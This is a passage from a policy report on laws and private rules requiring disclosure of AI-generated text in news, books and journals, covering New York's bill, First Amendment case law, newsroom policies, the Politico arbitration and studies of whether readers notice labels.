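The exemption does nothing to encourage accuracy. Copyright does not protect facts, so an editor who corrects a wrong date adds no authorship. An editor who confirmed every statement in an AI draft and changed nothing would still have to label it, while one who rewrote the draft in livelier prose without checking any facts might not. The EU's rule would require the label from the second editor but not the first, which seems to better address the New York legislature's complaint that AI content is often false.

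### Four texts under both laws

If a newspaper published a model-written article about a city's budget without editing it, New York's bill would require a label, because no person wrote any of it. The EU would also require one, unless a competent editor had checked the article and found nothing to change. If the article were about a basketball game, probably only New York's bill would require a label.

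If an editor reorganises the budget article, adds a new opening and rewrites most of the sentences, it is probably eligible for copyright and needs no label in New York. It may also no longer be "substantially" AI-written. Trimming it and fixing the grammar would probably not be enough. In the EU, the article can go unlabelled only if the editor has checked its substance, however much they rewrote.

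Translation is the hardest of the four to classify under New York's bill. When a model translates a reporter's Spanish article into English, it chooses every English word, so the text looks "substantially composed" by AI. But the Copyright Office accepts that people keep the rights in their own work if it is still perceptible in the model's output, and a translation would still show the reporter's selection of quotations and order of argument. The newspaper could therefore reasonably claim the exemption, though no court has considered such a claim. An EU publisher could avoid the question by having someone review the translation.

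An AI summary of the same reporter's article is less likely to be exempt, because it mostly restates facts in the model's words. It would probably need a label in New York if published alone, but might not if it were printed above the full article and a court treated the two as one piece of content. The European Commission's guidelines exempt a summary only if someone has checked the summary itself, even when it appears with the full article.

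### The sponsors' and unions' case

The Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) lists more than 30 unionised newsrooms as supporters, including those of The New York Times, Reuters and ProPublica. Managers at some of the same companies opposed the bill. In *NYNPA's Legislative Session Wrap-up*, Kennedy (2026) called it "disturbingly unconstitutional" on behalf of the state's newspaper publishers, and thanked staff at The New York Times and Hearst for helping with their association's work in the legislature that year.

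The unions' most practical argument is that newsrooms' promises about AI mean little if nobody can enforce them. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, which represents more than 27,000 media and other workers, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that publishers "can change them at will". Some unions have negotiated AI protections in their contracts, but the Freelancers Union points out in its memo that most freelancers have none. A law would cover their work as well.

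Schleuss uses AI himself to organise data and build interactive stories, so he is not asking newsrooms to give it up. He argues that language models work from probabilities and cannot tell fact from fiction, while a journalist's job is to find out what is true. The unions say that readers are entitled to know whether a journalist or a language model produced their news. In the Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), Elle Toussi of the Freelancers Union also objected to companies replacing freelancers with AI "away from the public eye".

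The fear of replacement stems from events at Business Insider, which announced mass layoffs in 2025 while declaring that it would fully embrace AI, according to one of the memos, from the Communications Workers of America's regional branch. A label would not stop a company from doing that, but it would let readers see the result and subscribe elsewhere. The NewsGuild of New York (2026) called the bill "an important first step", which is a fair description of what remains of the original.

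Fahy's main argument is about trust. She told the Senate that soon after she introduced the bill in 2025, an evidently AI-generated story claiming it had already passed appeared on a website that named no directors or sources. The story illustrates the problem well, but it also shows a weakness in her solution, because anonymous websites are the publishers least likely to label their content and the hardest to subpoena. Most of the burden would therefore fall on companies that can be identified.

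A better argument for making the duty universal is that it would at least subject competing newspapers to the same rule. If readers trust labelled articles less, a newspaper that voluntarily discloses its use of AI may lose readers to a rival that does not. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, who would enforce the law, lobbied for the bill, according to Kennedy.

### Why states can compel facts in advertising

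The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a state needs a good reason to make anyone publish a statement, even a true one. How strong that reason must be depends largely on whether the statement is attached to an advertisement.

The leading case is Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, ran a newspaper advertisement seeking clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but it did not mention that they might have to pay the costs of the lawsuit, which most non-lawyers don't distinguish from fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission.

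The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs consumers, so an advertiser has little ground to object if the state makes him add a relevant fact. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what is on offer if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Most ordinary consumer labels can pass this test.

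New York's law on synthetic performers depends on the same principle. Hochul signed it in December 2025, and since 9 June 2026 it has required people who produce advertisements to disclose any AI-generated performer who looks like a real person. Hoodline (2026) reports fines of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, the same as in the news bill. But the advertising law applies only to people who actually know that the performer is synthetic, and it covers speech meant to sell something.

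A state cannot compel every true statement, even in commerce. In International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy (1996), the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled against a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Vermont had not claimed that the milk was unsafe or different from other milk, and the court held that consumers' curiosity did not justify forcing producers to speak. The decision is narrow, since the same court later upheld a label for products containing mercury, where the state was trying to reduce pollution. An accurate AI-written article is uncomfortably similar to the milk, because the label would describe how it was made rather than any fault in it.

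### Why editorial speech has stronger protection

Courts generally apply strict scrutiny when a state regulates what newspapers print because of its content, and selling news does not by itself make it advertising. To pass this test, which few laws do, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Publishers most often cite Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974). The Miami Herald had printed editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. Florida law entitled a candidate to a free reply as prominent as the attack. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. It noted that replies take up space and cost money, and that editors might avoid controversy so they wouldn't have to print them. It added that the law would have been invalid even without those costs, because choosing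 what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job.

Tornillo wanted the paper to print his opinions, so the case did not decide whether a state could require a factual statement. Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988) came closer to that question. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they had collected over the previous year had gone to charity. The figure was true and donors might well have wanted it, but the Supreme Court struck the requirement down because the request for money was intertwined with fully protected speech about the cause. The Court held that compelled facts burden such speech just as compelled opinions do. The state had other options, such as publishing the figures itself and prosecuting fraud.

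In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court limited the more lenient test for advertising. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post an accurate notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. By 5 votes to 4, the Court found that the Zauderer test did not apply, because the notice was not about the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a notice that required unlicensed centres to disclose a fact about themselves, that they were unlicensed, because California had not shown that people were actually confused and the required wording could drown out the centres' own message. The Court said it was not questioning familiar health and safety warnings.

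Washington Post v. McManus (2019) applied these principles to newspapers' websites. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites that carried political advertisements to publish who had bought them and for how much, and to keep records for state inspectors. Several newspapers sued. The federal appeals court for the region ruled for them without deciding whether strict scrutiny applied, because the law failed even a milder test. Russian operatives had mainly used free social media posts, which the law did not cover, and Google had stopped selling political advertisements in Maryland instead of complying. The judges were also troubled that state officials could inspect a newspaper's records. The decision does not bind New York courts, but it is a close precedent for the attorney general's subpoenas.

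### How each side applies the cases

Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to the New York bill. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which provides legal help to journalists, agrees that the rules for commercial disclosures do not apply to editorial decisions. He told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that a compulsory label for AI but no other newsroom technology would force publishers "to take a position on this public controversy".

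A notice saying that a model wrote an article can be open to Rottman's objection even if it is true, as the notice in the Californian pregnancy centres was. The New York legislature made the objection easier to argue by writing into the bill that AI content is false, misleading and plagiarised. A publisher whose AI-written storm warning is accurate could plausibly say that the state wants it to print a criticism of itself.

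Opponents worry at least as much about enforcement. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues that the bill invites courts and the attorney general to supervise how newsrooms use technology, and that newsrooms might then hesitate to criticise the officials who enforce it. In the Senate, Borrello raised the possibility of politically motivated cases. An attorney general who disliked a newspaper's coverage could demand its chatbot records, which might contain notes from confidential interviews. New York law shields journalists' sources, but the bill does not explain how that protection would apply to such records.

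Rottman also fears that judges could use injunctions to stop publication. The bill would let a court forbid only further violations, and a publisher could comply by adding a label. But a publisher unsure whether a text was exempt would still have to label it, withhold it or risk punishment for disobeying a court.

Supporters have some precedents, though fewer than opponents. According to Kennedy, who opposes the bill, when Borrello asked Fahy about compelled speech, she answered that the state already requires labels on other products that may be harmful. The Supreme Court left product warnings alone in the pregnancy-centre case. But the comparison is weak because a newspaper can usually harm its readers only through what it tells them, and the First Amendment makes that kind of harm difficult to regulate.

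A footnote in Riley is more useful to supporters. In it, the Court wrote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, which is a short fact about who is speaking. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Court upheld a requirement that certain political broadcasts name who was responsible for them. New York could argue that an AI label is the same kind of information. But the Court ruled in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995) that Ohio could not make a woman put her name on leaflets about a school tax, because an author is normally free to leave out facts about herself.

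The state could also argue from the copyright exemption that, if the bill reaches only text without a human author, the label doesn't burden anyone's expression. But the newspaper still chose to publish the text, and in the Miami Herald case the Supreme Court protected a newspaper's choice of what to publish without asking who had written the material. Lewis Publishing v. Morgan is little help to the state, because that decision depended on publishers' access to cheap postage.

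If strict scrutiny applies, the bill will probably fail because it is not narrowly tailored. It would require labels on accurate AI articles, but not on false articles written by people or on a false AI article that someone had creatively rewritten. If the aim is to protect jobs, a label is an indirect way to do it, and a court might not accept favouring one group of writers as a reason to compel speech. Calvert adds that a law on speech must be clear enough to follow, and that leaving "substantially" undefined gives the attorney general wide discretion. The bill allows a court to strike down one part and keep the others, but little would be left without the label requirement.

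A narrower law might survive, such as one forbidding publishers to put an invented reporter's name on AI-written articles, since the name would be a false statement about who wrote them. This would resemble the ban on reviews by invented customers. It would not give the unions what they asked for, because a publisher could comply by printing no name. Rottman's own suggestion is that states protect journalists' ability to bargain over AI in their contracts.

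Courts may soon provide more guidance. The satirical website The Babylon Bee has sued New Mexico over a law requiring disclosures on AI-generated satire, arguing that a label "spoils the joke", according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*. A win would help New York's publishers, but less than it might seem, because a label can ruin satire but doesn't ruin a budget report.

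### Hochul's veto of accuracy warnings

In June 2026 The Post-Journal predicted that Hochul would probably sign the news bill, because she had just promoted the synthetic-performer law as "simple, honest disclosure". Her later veto of a bill requiring AI systems to warn users of possible errors makes that less likely. The legislature had passed the vetoed bill almost unanimously, and some companies would have had to change very little to comply. Campbell reports that ChatGPT already shows such a warning, while Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, has one only in its terms of service.

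Hochul wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". She thought applying it to artistic work might raise constitutional as well as practical problems. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had lobbied against the bill using the constitutional argument. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her on it. Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, hopes to negotiate a compromise in 2027 and said he and the governor might disagree only on "the how".

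The news bill is narrower because it does not cover chatbots and has a threshold and an exemption. But it regulates newspapers and broadcasters, whose editorial choices have the strongest constitutional protection, and its definition of news media includes entertainment. If the governor found a general accuracy notice constitutionally doubtful, she would have at least as much reason to doubt this bill. Still, her record does not show general hostility to labels, and the unions behind the bill have considerable influence in her party.

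She could also sign the bill on the condition that lawmakers amend it the following year. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reports that Hochul had decided 61 bills by 23 November, signing 40 and vetoing 21, and that she had negotiated such amendments for at least five. Defining "substantially" and requiring that the publisher knew about the AI would answer two of the objections, but would not settle whether the state can require the label at all.

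### Books and federal proposals

Another New York bill, S.7922, would require publishers to tell buyers before a sale if generative AI had helped create a book "wholly or partially". It would cover printed and digital books, including puzzles and games, according to the summary on LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08331* (2025), a page that lists related bills. Amazon's rule requires authors to inform only Amazon, so this bill would extend disclosure to readers. Its threshold is far lower than the news bill's, and a novelist who had a chatbot rewrite one page might have to disclose it. Books have full First Amendment protection, so the state's best argument would be that it was regulating the sale and not the contents. Courts have disagreed on that distinction in cases about memoirs.

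Congress has considered broader duties. Representative Ritchie Torres of New York introduced the AI Disclosure Act of 2023, which would have required generative AI output to carry the sentence "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence" and had the FTC enforce the rule. The same year, Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy proposed the AI Labeling Act, which mainly placed duties on AI developers. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended. A notice that a chatbot attaches to its own output would do little for newspaper readers, because the writer could delete it when pasting the text into an article.

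In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. If Hochul signs the news bill, New York may therefore have to defend it against the federal government as well as the state's newspapers.

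## Rules that newsrooms, book publishers and journals set for themselves

A newspaper's rules for its own writers can be stricter than the law, because the First Amendment restricts what New York can make a newspaper print but not what the newspaper can demand of its writers. In May 2026, The New York Times reminded its freelancers that they may not use generative AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing, as Harrison Dupré reported in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*. Asking a chatbot to fix commas would break this rule, although neither the EU's Act nor New York's bill would require a label for it.

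Like a law, a private disclosure rule sets out when disclosure is required, who must disclose and what the penalty is, but the disclosure often goes to a different audience. Freelancers tell an editor, self-published authors tell Amazon and scientists tell a journal, and the recipient decides whether to tell readers. The penalty is usually lost work or a damaged reputation. In most cases, the company that wrote the rule also decides whether someone has broken it.

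### Newsroom policies

Newsrooms began publishing AI policies in 2023, the year the news site Futurism revealed that the technology site CNET was running AI-generated articles without telling readers, according to Popular Science's *Associated Press sets its first AI rules for journalists*. Several of the early policies were close to bans. Fortune (2023) reported that the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies other outlets, would not use AI for text or images it published. Canada's public broadcaster, the CBC, was less restrictive. It promised "full disclosure" of any AI-generated content and said a journalist would vouch for everything it published, according to the trade site Subscription Insider.

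The AP has since relaxed its rule in stages. It first allowed a few experiments, including machine translation of its English stories into Spanish, which a journalist then edited. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* reports that the AP labels these translations because translating "can represent a considerable change to a story". By July 2026, AP journalists could also use AI for early research, transcription, document summaries, grammar, headlines and story summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). Journalists must review all AI output and may not use AI to replace original reporting or fact-checking.

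According to the broadcasting trade publication IBC, the BBC labels AI use wherever the audience might feel misled without a label. Its examples are live text commentaries and software that swaps the face of someone who needs to stay anonymous. Independent producers are supposed to tell the person at the BBC who commissioned the programme about any AI use that might need disclosure. The BBC's test of whether people might feel misled would probably have covered Casdorff's columns in Tagesspiegel, which the EU's rule could miss if an editor had reviewed them. But the BBC's written guidance also says that "any use of AI" in making or distributing content must be clear to the audience, which, taken literally, would include using a spell-checker.

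The *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which the American journalism institute Poynter wrote for newsrooms to adapt, refers to stories in which AI plays a "major role". This phrase is about as vague as "substantially" in New York's bill, but vagueness does less harm in a private policy because an editor who misjudges what counts as major can expect a disagreement with a colleague rather than a lawsuit from the attorney general.

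The New York Times has different AI rules for freelancers and staff. Freelancers may use AI for "high-level" brainstorming but may not put their submissions into an AI tool. The policy also covers Google's AI Overviews, which appear above many ordinary search results. Staff have received AI training, a set of approved products and an internal tool called Echo, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools*. There is some logic to the difference, because the paper can choose and supervise the tools its employees use but not those on a freelancer's laptop. Readers cannot tell from a byline which rules the writer had to follow.

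Most newsrooms with AI policies prohibit using generative AI to write or to create images, according to a July 2026 guide in the Columbia Journalism Review. Labels are unnecessary if everyone obeys the ban, but a writer who breaks it has a strong reason to keep quiet. A writer who only has to add a note loses much less by disclosing AI use.

### Invented writers and an invented quotation

Wired announced in 2023 that it would not publish AI-generated stories unless the use of AI was the point of the story. In 2025 it had to remove an article by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance journalist, and Business Insider also removed articles. In 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, admitted that it had published an AI-written column by another invented author. According to Tobitt, both writers gave themselves away by sending invoices that did not match their names.

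The evidence came from the payment, not the text, as it had with the hidden sponsors of earlier decades. Neither outlet could do much more than take the work down and admit the mistake, because there was no real freelancer to dismiss. A rule that asks writers to declare their use of AI is useless against someone who is already lying about who they are. Checking a new contributor's identity before publication would work better, and no one would have to judge the prose.

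The New York Times made a more serious error on 15 April 2026, in an article by its Canada bureau chief about Prime Minister Mark Carney. The article quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, but the words came from an AI tool that had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The paper corrected the article weeks later and admitted that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned".

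An AI label would probably not have prevented this. The tool supplied one remark in an article by a human reporter, far too little to count as "substantially composed" under New York's bill. The reporter had apparently used AI for research, which most disclosure rules treat as less serious than using it to write. But research use can do more harm to accuracy, since an invented quotation is more damaging than a paragraph of correct machine-written background.

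Penalties for such failures vary widely. The Times corrected the Poilievre article, but a few weeks before that article appeared, the technology site Ars Technica had fired a writer for a similar error. In April the Times cut ties with a freelancer who admitted using AI for a book review that contained plagiarism. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she said she had used AI to write it. The employers may have had good, undisclosed reasons for some of these differences, but a writer could not have predicted the penalty from the published rules.

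### The Politico arbitration

A union contract can stop a newsroom from being the sole judge of whether it has broken its own rules. Politico, an American political news company, agreed its first contract with its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, in 2024. The contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before Politico introduces AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires Politico to follow its own ethical standards and provide human oversight when it uses AI for newsgathering, which allowed the union to enforce what had been an internal ethics policy.

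The union accused Politico of breaking the contract through two AI products. Live Summaries produced AI-written coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October. Capitol AI Report-Builder generated policy reports of about 500 words for subscribers to the company's premium service. The reports had headlines and cited articles by Politico's journalists.

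The union filed its first grievances in August 2024. When management did not resolve them, the dispute went to an arbitrator, a private judge authorized by a contract to settle disagreements. According to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, a Politico editor argued that AI could not and should not meet the ethical standards that apply to journalists. But Politico published the summaries on its own homepage, where readers would naturally have expected its usual standards, even though a code of ethics makes some demands that only a person can meet.

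The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) lists the findings. Politico had posted the summaries prominently on its homepage, outside its normal publishing system and without human editing. The summaries contained factual errors and breaches of the company's style rules that nobody corrected. Nobody had reviewed the reports for subscribers either, and the arbitrator called some of them "erroneous and even absurd". Politico had not given the union notice or a chance to bargain over either product. The arbitrator wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if the goal was speed and accuracy could be sacrificed, but that these tools were not yet as reliable as people.

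This account comes mostly from the union, but Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, according to the British trade magazine Press Gazette. After months of further talks, the company agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). The union did not mention a fine or compensation in its announcement.

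The contract required Politico to give the union notice and to have people oversee the AI, but not to tell readers anything. An AI label on the summaries would therefore not have fixed the breach. Politico could have published them unlabelled without breaking these terms if it had bargained with the union and assigned an editor to them. In this respect the contract resembles the EU's human-review exemption more than New York's bill, even though the unions behind the bill want labels.

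Few journalists have such a contract. About one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey that Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* cites. Another 41% said they would join one if they could.

### Amazon's declaration rule

Amazon began requiring self-publishing authors to declare AI-generated material in September 2023, after months of discussions with the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation (Authors Guild's *Amazon’s New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*). Authors must declare such material, including cover art, whenever they publish a new book or republish an edited one. Amazon KDP's guidelines do not require them to declare that they used AI to brainstorm.

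When Amazon introduced the rule, it had no plans to show buyers the declarations, according to Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform*. In late November 2026, the guidelines still contained no promise to do so. Amazon uses software and human reviewers to find violations. It can request more information about a book, reject it or remove it from sale, and authors can appeal a removal.

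Outsiders cannot measure how many authors comply, because the declarations are private. A study that Rogelberg (2026) described in *'They're likely to get squeezed'* found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated, but buyers cannot tell how many of the authors declared this to Amazon.

Amazon's KDP rule on AI content has not changed since 2023, although a trade article claimed in November 2026 that Amazon had tightened it. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies of the guidelines with the live page and found the AI section identical. Entangled Text sells AI writing software and so has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

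In 2026 Amazon reduced the number of books an author can publish to two titles per format a week. Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles* reported a limit of three a day in 2023. A novelist working at Coral Hart's pace of more than one book every two days would exceed the new limit. Amazon can enforce it by counting titles, without deciding who or what wrote them. However, the limit also slows down fast human authors, and it does not inform readers that AI wrote a particular novel.

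### Publishing contracts and "Shy Girl"

Traditional publishers rely mainly on warranties, enforceable promises in the author's contract. Penguin Random House requires authors to supply "original" work, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). That word is ambiguous for AI-generated text, because a model can produce a chapter that copies nobody but that the author didn't write. The company has therefore trained its editors to agree on limits on AI use with each author. It was the only one of the five largest American publishers to answer the magazine's questions.

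The best-known dispute concerns "Shy Girl", a horror novel that Mia Ballard self-published in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain that November. It sold about 1,800 print copies there, according to Newswav's *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI*. Hachette's Orbit imprint planned an American edition for spring 2026, although readers had been complaining for months that the prose looked machine-written.

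In March 2026 The New York Times showed Hachette evidence that AI had generated much of the novel *Shy Girl*. Hachette cancelled the American edition the next day, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and discontinued the British one. Part of the evidence came from Pangram, a detector that estimates whether AI wrote a text. A test by its founder suggested that 78% of the novel was AI-generated. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that The New York Times's own analysis, which used several detectors, found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives.

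Ballard denies using AI. She says a friend who edited the book used AI without her knowledge, and that she is taking legal action. If her account is true, the book might not have counted as AI-generated under Amazon's rule, which treats AI editing of an author's own text as assistance. A detector's score cannot settle the question, because it does not show who used AI or what the draft looked like beforehand.

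Hachette said it was protecting "original creative expression and storytelling". Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, thinks it was responding to the market, since it acted only after readers and reviewers had objected. Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant, finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had seen the online complaints, which were easy to find.

Publishers also use AI themselves. Hachette says on its website that it uses AI for "operational" tasks, including short marketing texts, but not for "creative" ones. In a Wired feature summarised by The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors*, bestselling authors complained anonymously that large publishers were forcing AI tools into their work and that the results included invented quotations. A warranty of originality does not protect the author from this, because only the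 author gives it.

Later in 2026, two other novelists lost deals or representation before anyone had established how they wrote their books. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, had a two-book deal with a Macmillan imprint, reportedly worth $2.4 million, after 14 bidders competed. His agents withdrew the manuscript on 29 July. They said they had asked him about AI use while submitting the book to publishers and could no longer substantiate his answers. SmarterArticles points out that they did not say a machine had written the book. Falade says the work is his and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages.

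In November a British agent dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's novel "Wild Horse Country", which already had publishers in several countries. The agency's contract with its authors prohibited AI, and the agent had asked Mertens directly about AI. In a letter to colleagues that Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, the agent acknowledged seeing eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. The AI detector Pangram had flagged the book, but Schmidt notes that two other detectors had not. Mertens denies using AI to write the novel, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

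Publishers have a commercial reason to act on a suspicion of machine writing, because they may be unable to stop others from copying a machine-written book. But an author who has kept every draft, even eleven of them, can still lose a contract, so it is unclear what records an honest novelist should keep.

### Certificates of human authorship

Some writers' organisations prefer to label books that people wrote. The Authors Guild introduced the Human Authored mark in the United States, and it became available to the almost 3,000 members of the Writers' Union of Canada in November 2026. Authors can use AI for research and outlining and still certify a book, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). A novel whose plot came from a chatbot could therefore carry the mark if a person wrote the sentences.

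Authors can use the mark without confessing to anything, so honest authors have a reason to use it. A false certificate is also usually easier to challenge than silence, because it is an explicit false statement. But buyers can infer very little from the absence of a mark while most human authors don't have one, either because they never applied or because they don't belong to a participating organisation. The certificate also depends heavily on the author's word, and an accused author would need the same kind of evidence that failed to help Mertens.

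Publishers in Belgium are considering a similar mark. Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use. The contract can require more detail than would fit on a sticker, but the disclosures go to the contracting parties, so readers would see them only if the publisher chose to print them.

### Scholarly journals

Journals do not accept AI as an author because authors must be accountable for the work. A model cannot respond to a reader's letter about a doubtful figure, declare a financial conflict of interest, or be dismissed for inventing data. Listing a chatbot as co-author would suggest that the human authors were not responsible for part of the article, although it might look transparent.

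Journals ask researchers to disclose what an AI tool did and to take full responsibility for the result. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, updated its policy in August 2026. The new guidance explains when and how authors must disclose different uses of AI and why it prohibits some of them, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). Authors remain responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, including anything a model wrote.

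A journal can reject a manuscript, or correct or retract a published article. Retraction publicly marks the article as unreliable and can do lasting damage to a researcher's reputation, so it may be a stronger sanction than removing a newspaper column. But journals can be very slow to retract. The review of Roundup's safety was retracted only eight years after lawsuits exposed Monsanto's email about ghostwriting.

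### Can private rules replace the law?

Jon Schleuss, the union president who supports New York's bill, complains that newsrooms can ignore their AI policies or change them whenever they like. In about three years, for example, the AP went from excluding AI from anything it published to allowing AI-drafted headlines and summaries, which journalists still have to check. The change may have been a sensible response to better tools, but readers who had relied on the 2023 policy had no say in it.

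Private rules change at very different speeds, although the usual argument for them is that they can keep up with the technology. The AP expected in 2023 to revise its guidance as often as every three months, while Amazon's rule has stayed the same for three years. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, is revising its code of ethics for the first time in 12 years, partly because of AI, as Noveck (2026) reported in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*. One editor can change a newsroom's rules quickly, but an association that has to consult its members may be no faster than a parliament. The society's code will remain voluntary.

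Publishers have a reason to keep their promises. More than 60% of people in a 2025 survey by Trusting News, a project that advises newsrooms, said news organisations should use AI only if they had clear ethical policies for it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. But a publisher that breaks a promise loses readers only if they find out, and the audit of American newspapers found that the papers rarely disclosed AI text.

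The argument about state control is stronger. No attorney general can use the AP's guidelines to demand a reporter's chatbot records, and a newspaper can adopt labeling rules that a court might not let the state impose. But private power is also dangerous, especially for individual writers. Somebody would have had to prove a breach before a court ordered Falade to give up a contract, whereas his agents needed only to lose confidence in his account.

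The Politico case avoided some of these problems. An independent arbitrator heard both sides and applied standards the company had already accepted, without giving a government official authority over its journalism. The ruling took 15 months and came long after the convention and the election. The contract also gave readers no right to a label, but a union could bargain for one, and management could not then drop that promise on its own while the contract was in force.

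## Whether readers notice and understand labels

A contract or statute can require a label on an article, but the label informs readers only if they notice and understand it. Researchers have tested noticing and understanding most thoroughly with labels on native advertising, which publishers were using long before chatbots could write news.

### Labels on sponsored articles

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, then at the University of Georgia, ran two experiments for a 2016 article in the Journal of Advertising. In the first, 242 people read a web page with two stories, one of which was an advertisement that quoted an executive of an invented company. The advertisement's label had one of four wordings and appeared in one of three positions on the page. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified the story as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising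 is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

Readers were seven times as likely to recognise the ad when its label used "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used "brand voice" or "presented by". The exact ratio is shaky because only 17 people recognised the ad at all. The direction is easy to believe, though, since "brand voice" is trade jargon and even a careful reader could miss that someone had paid.

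In the second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked participants' eyes. They found that 40% of people looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle of the article, and 60% when it was at the bottom. The top position probably did worst because people have learned to skip the strip above a headline, where websites put menus and banner ads. Only 17% of the participants recognised the article as an advertisement, so many of them must have looked at the label without understanding it.

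Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, used a larger and more representative sample of 800 American adults. Most of them read a real advertisement for Bank of America, a 515-word article about banking by phone, on a page from Vox, The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. Just 9% of these readers recognised it as advertising. The rate depended on the label:

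| Feature | Version | Readers who recognised the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Appearance | Small, light-grey text | 5.5% |
| | Large text in a red box | 11.0% |
| Bank's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

The evidence for the logo is the weakest of the three. An earlier experiment by Wojdynski found that a logo helped some readers but led others to mistake the label for a separate display ad.

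These rates may be somewhat too low. Participants had to say that the page contained advertising and then explain where, so the experiment could have missed people who understood the label but thought "advertising" meant banners. Even with a large undercount, most readers would still have been unaware of the advertising. They also paid little attention to the rest of the page. Only 27% of those who saw the Vox page could pick Vox from a list of five news organisations afterwards.

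Amazeen and Wojdynski also cite evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers recognised the ads too easily. Newspapers may have their own reasons to keep AI notices discreet, though no advertiser is paying them to do so.

### Noticing an AI label

Some readers miss AI notices even when told to read them. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) put notices at the top of short news articles and told 40 participants to read the notice first. The participants were recruited on a research campus, and most knew a good deal about AI. Six later admitted that they had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session. People skimming the news on a phone would probably miss notices more often.

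Among the remaining participants, some saw a one-line notice and others saw a paragraph that explained what the AI had done and that a person had reviewed the article. People who saw the one-line notice rested their eyes on the page for about 19% longer in total and made about 18% more eye jumps. They had fewer words to read, so reading the notice cannot account for the difference. Prajod and colleagues suggest that the short notice left readers with an unanswered question, and that they then searched the article for signs of AI. This is plausible, but the eye-tracking data come from only 30 people split into two groups, and the one-line group may simply have contained slower readers.

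Interviews give the explanation some support. One of the short notices told readers that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", and a participant doubted that their mother would know what that meant. Most participants preferred the paragraph, but six predicted that readers would skip it, as they skip cookie notices. Fifteen suggested a short notice that readers could expand for more detail.

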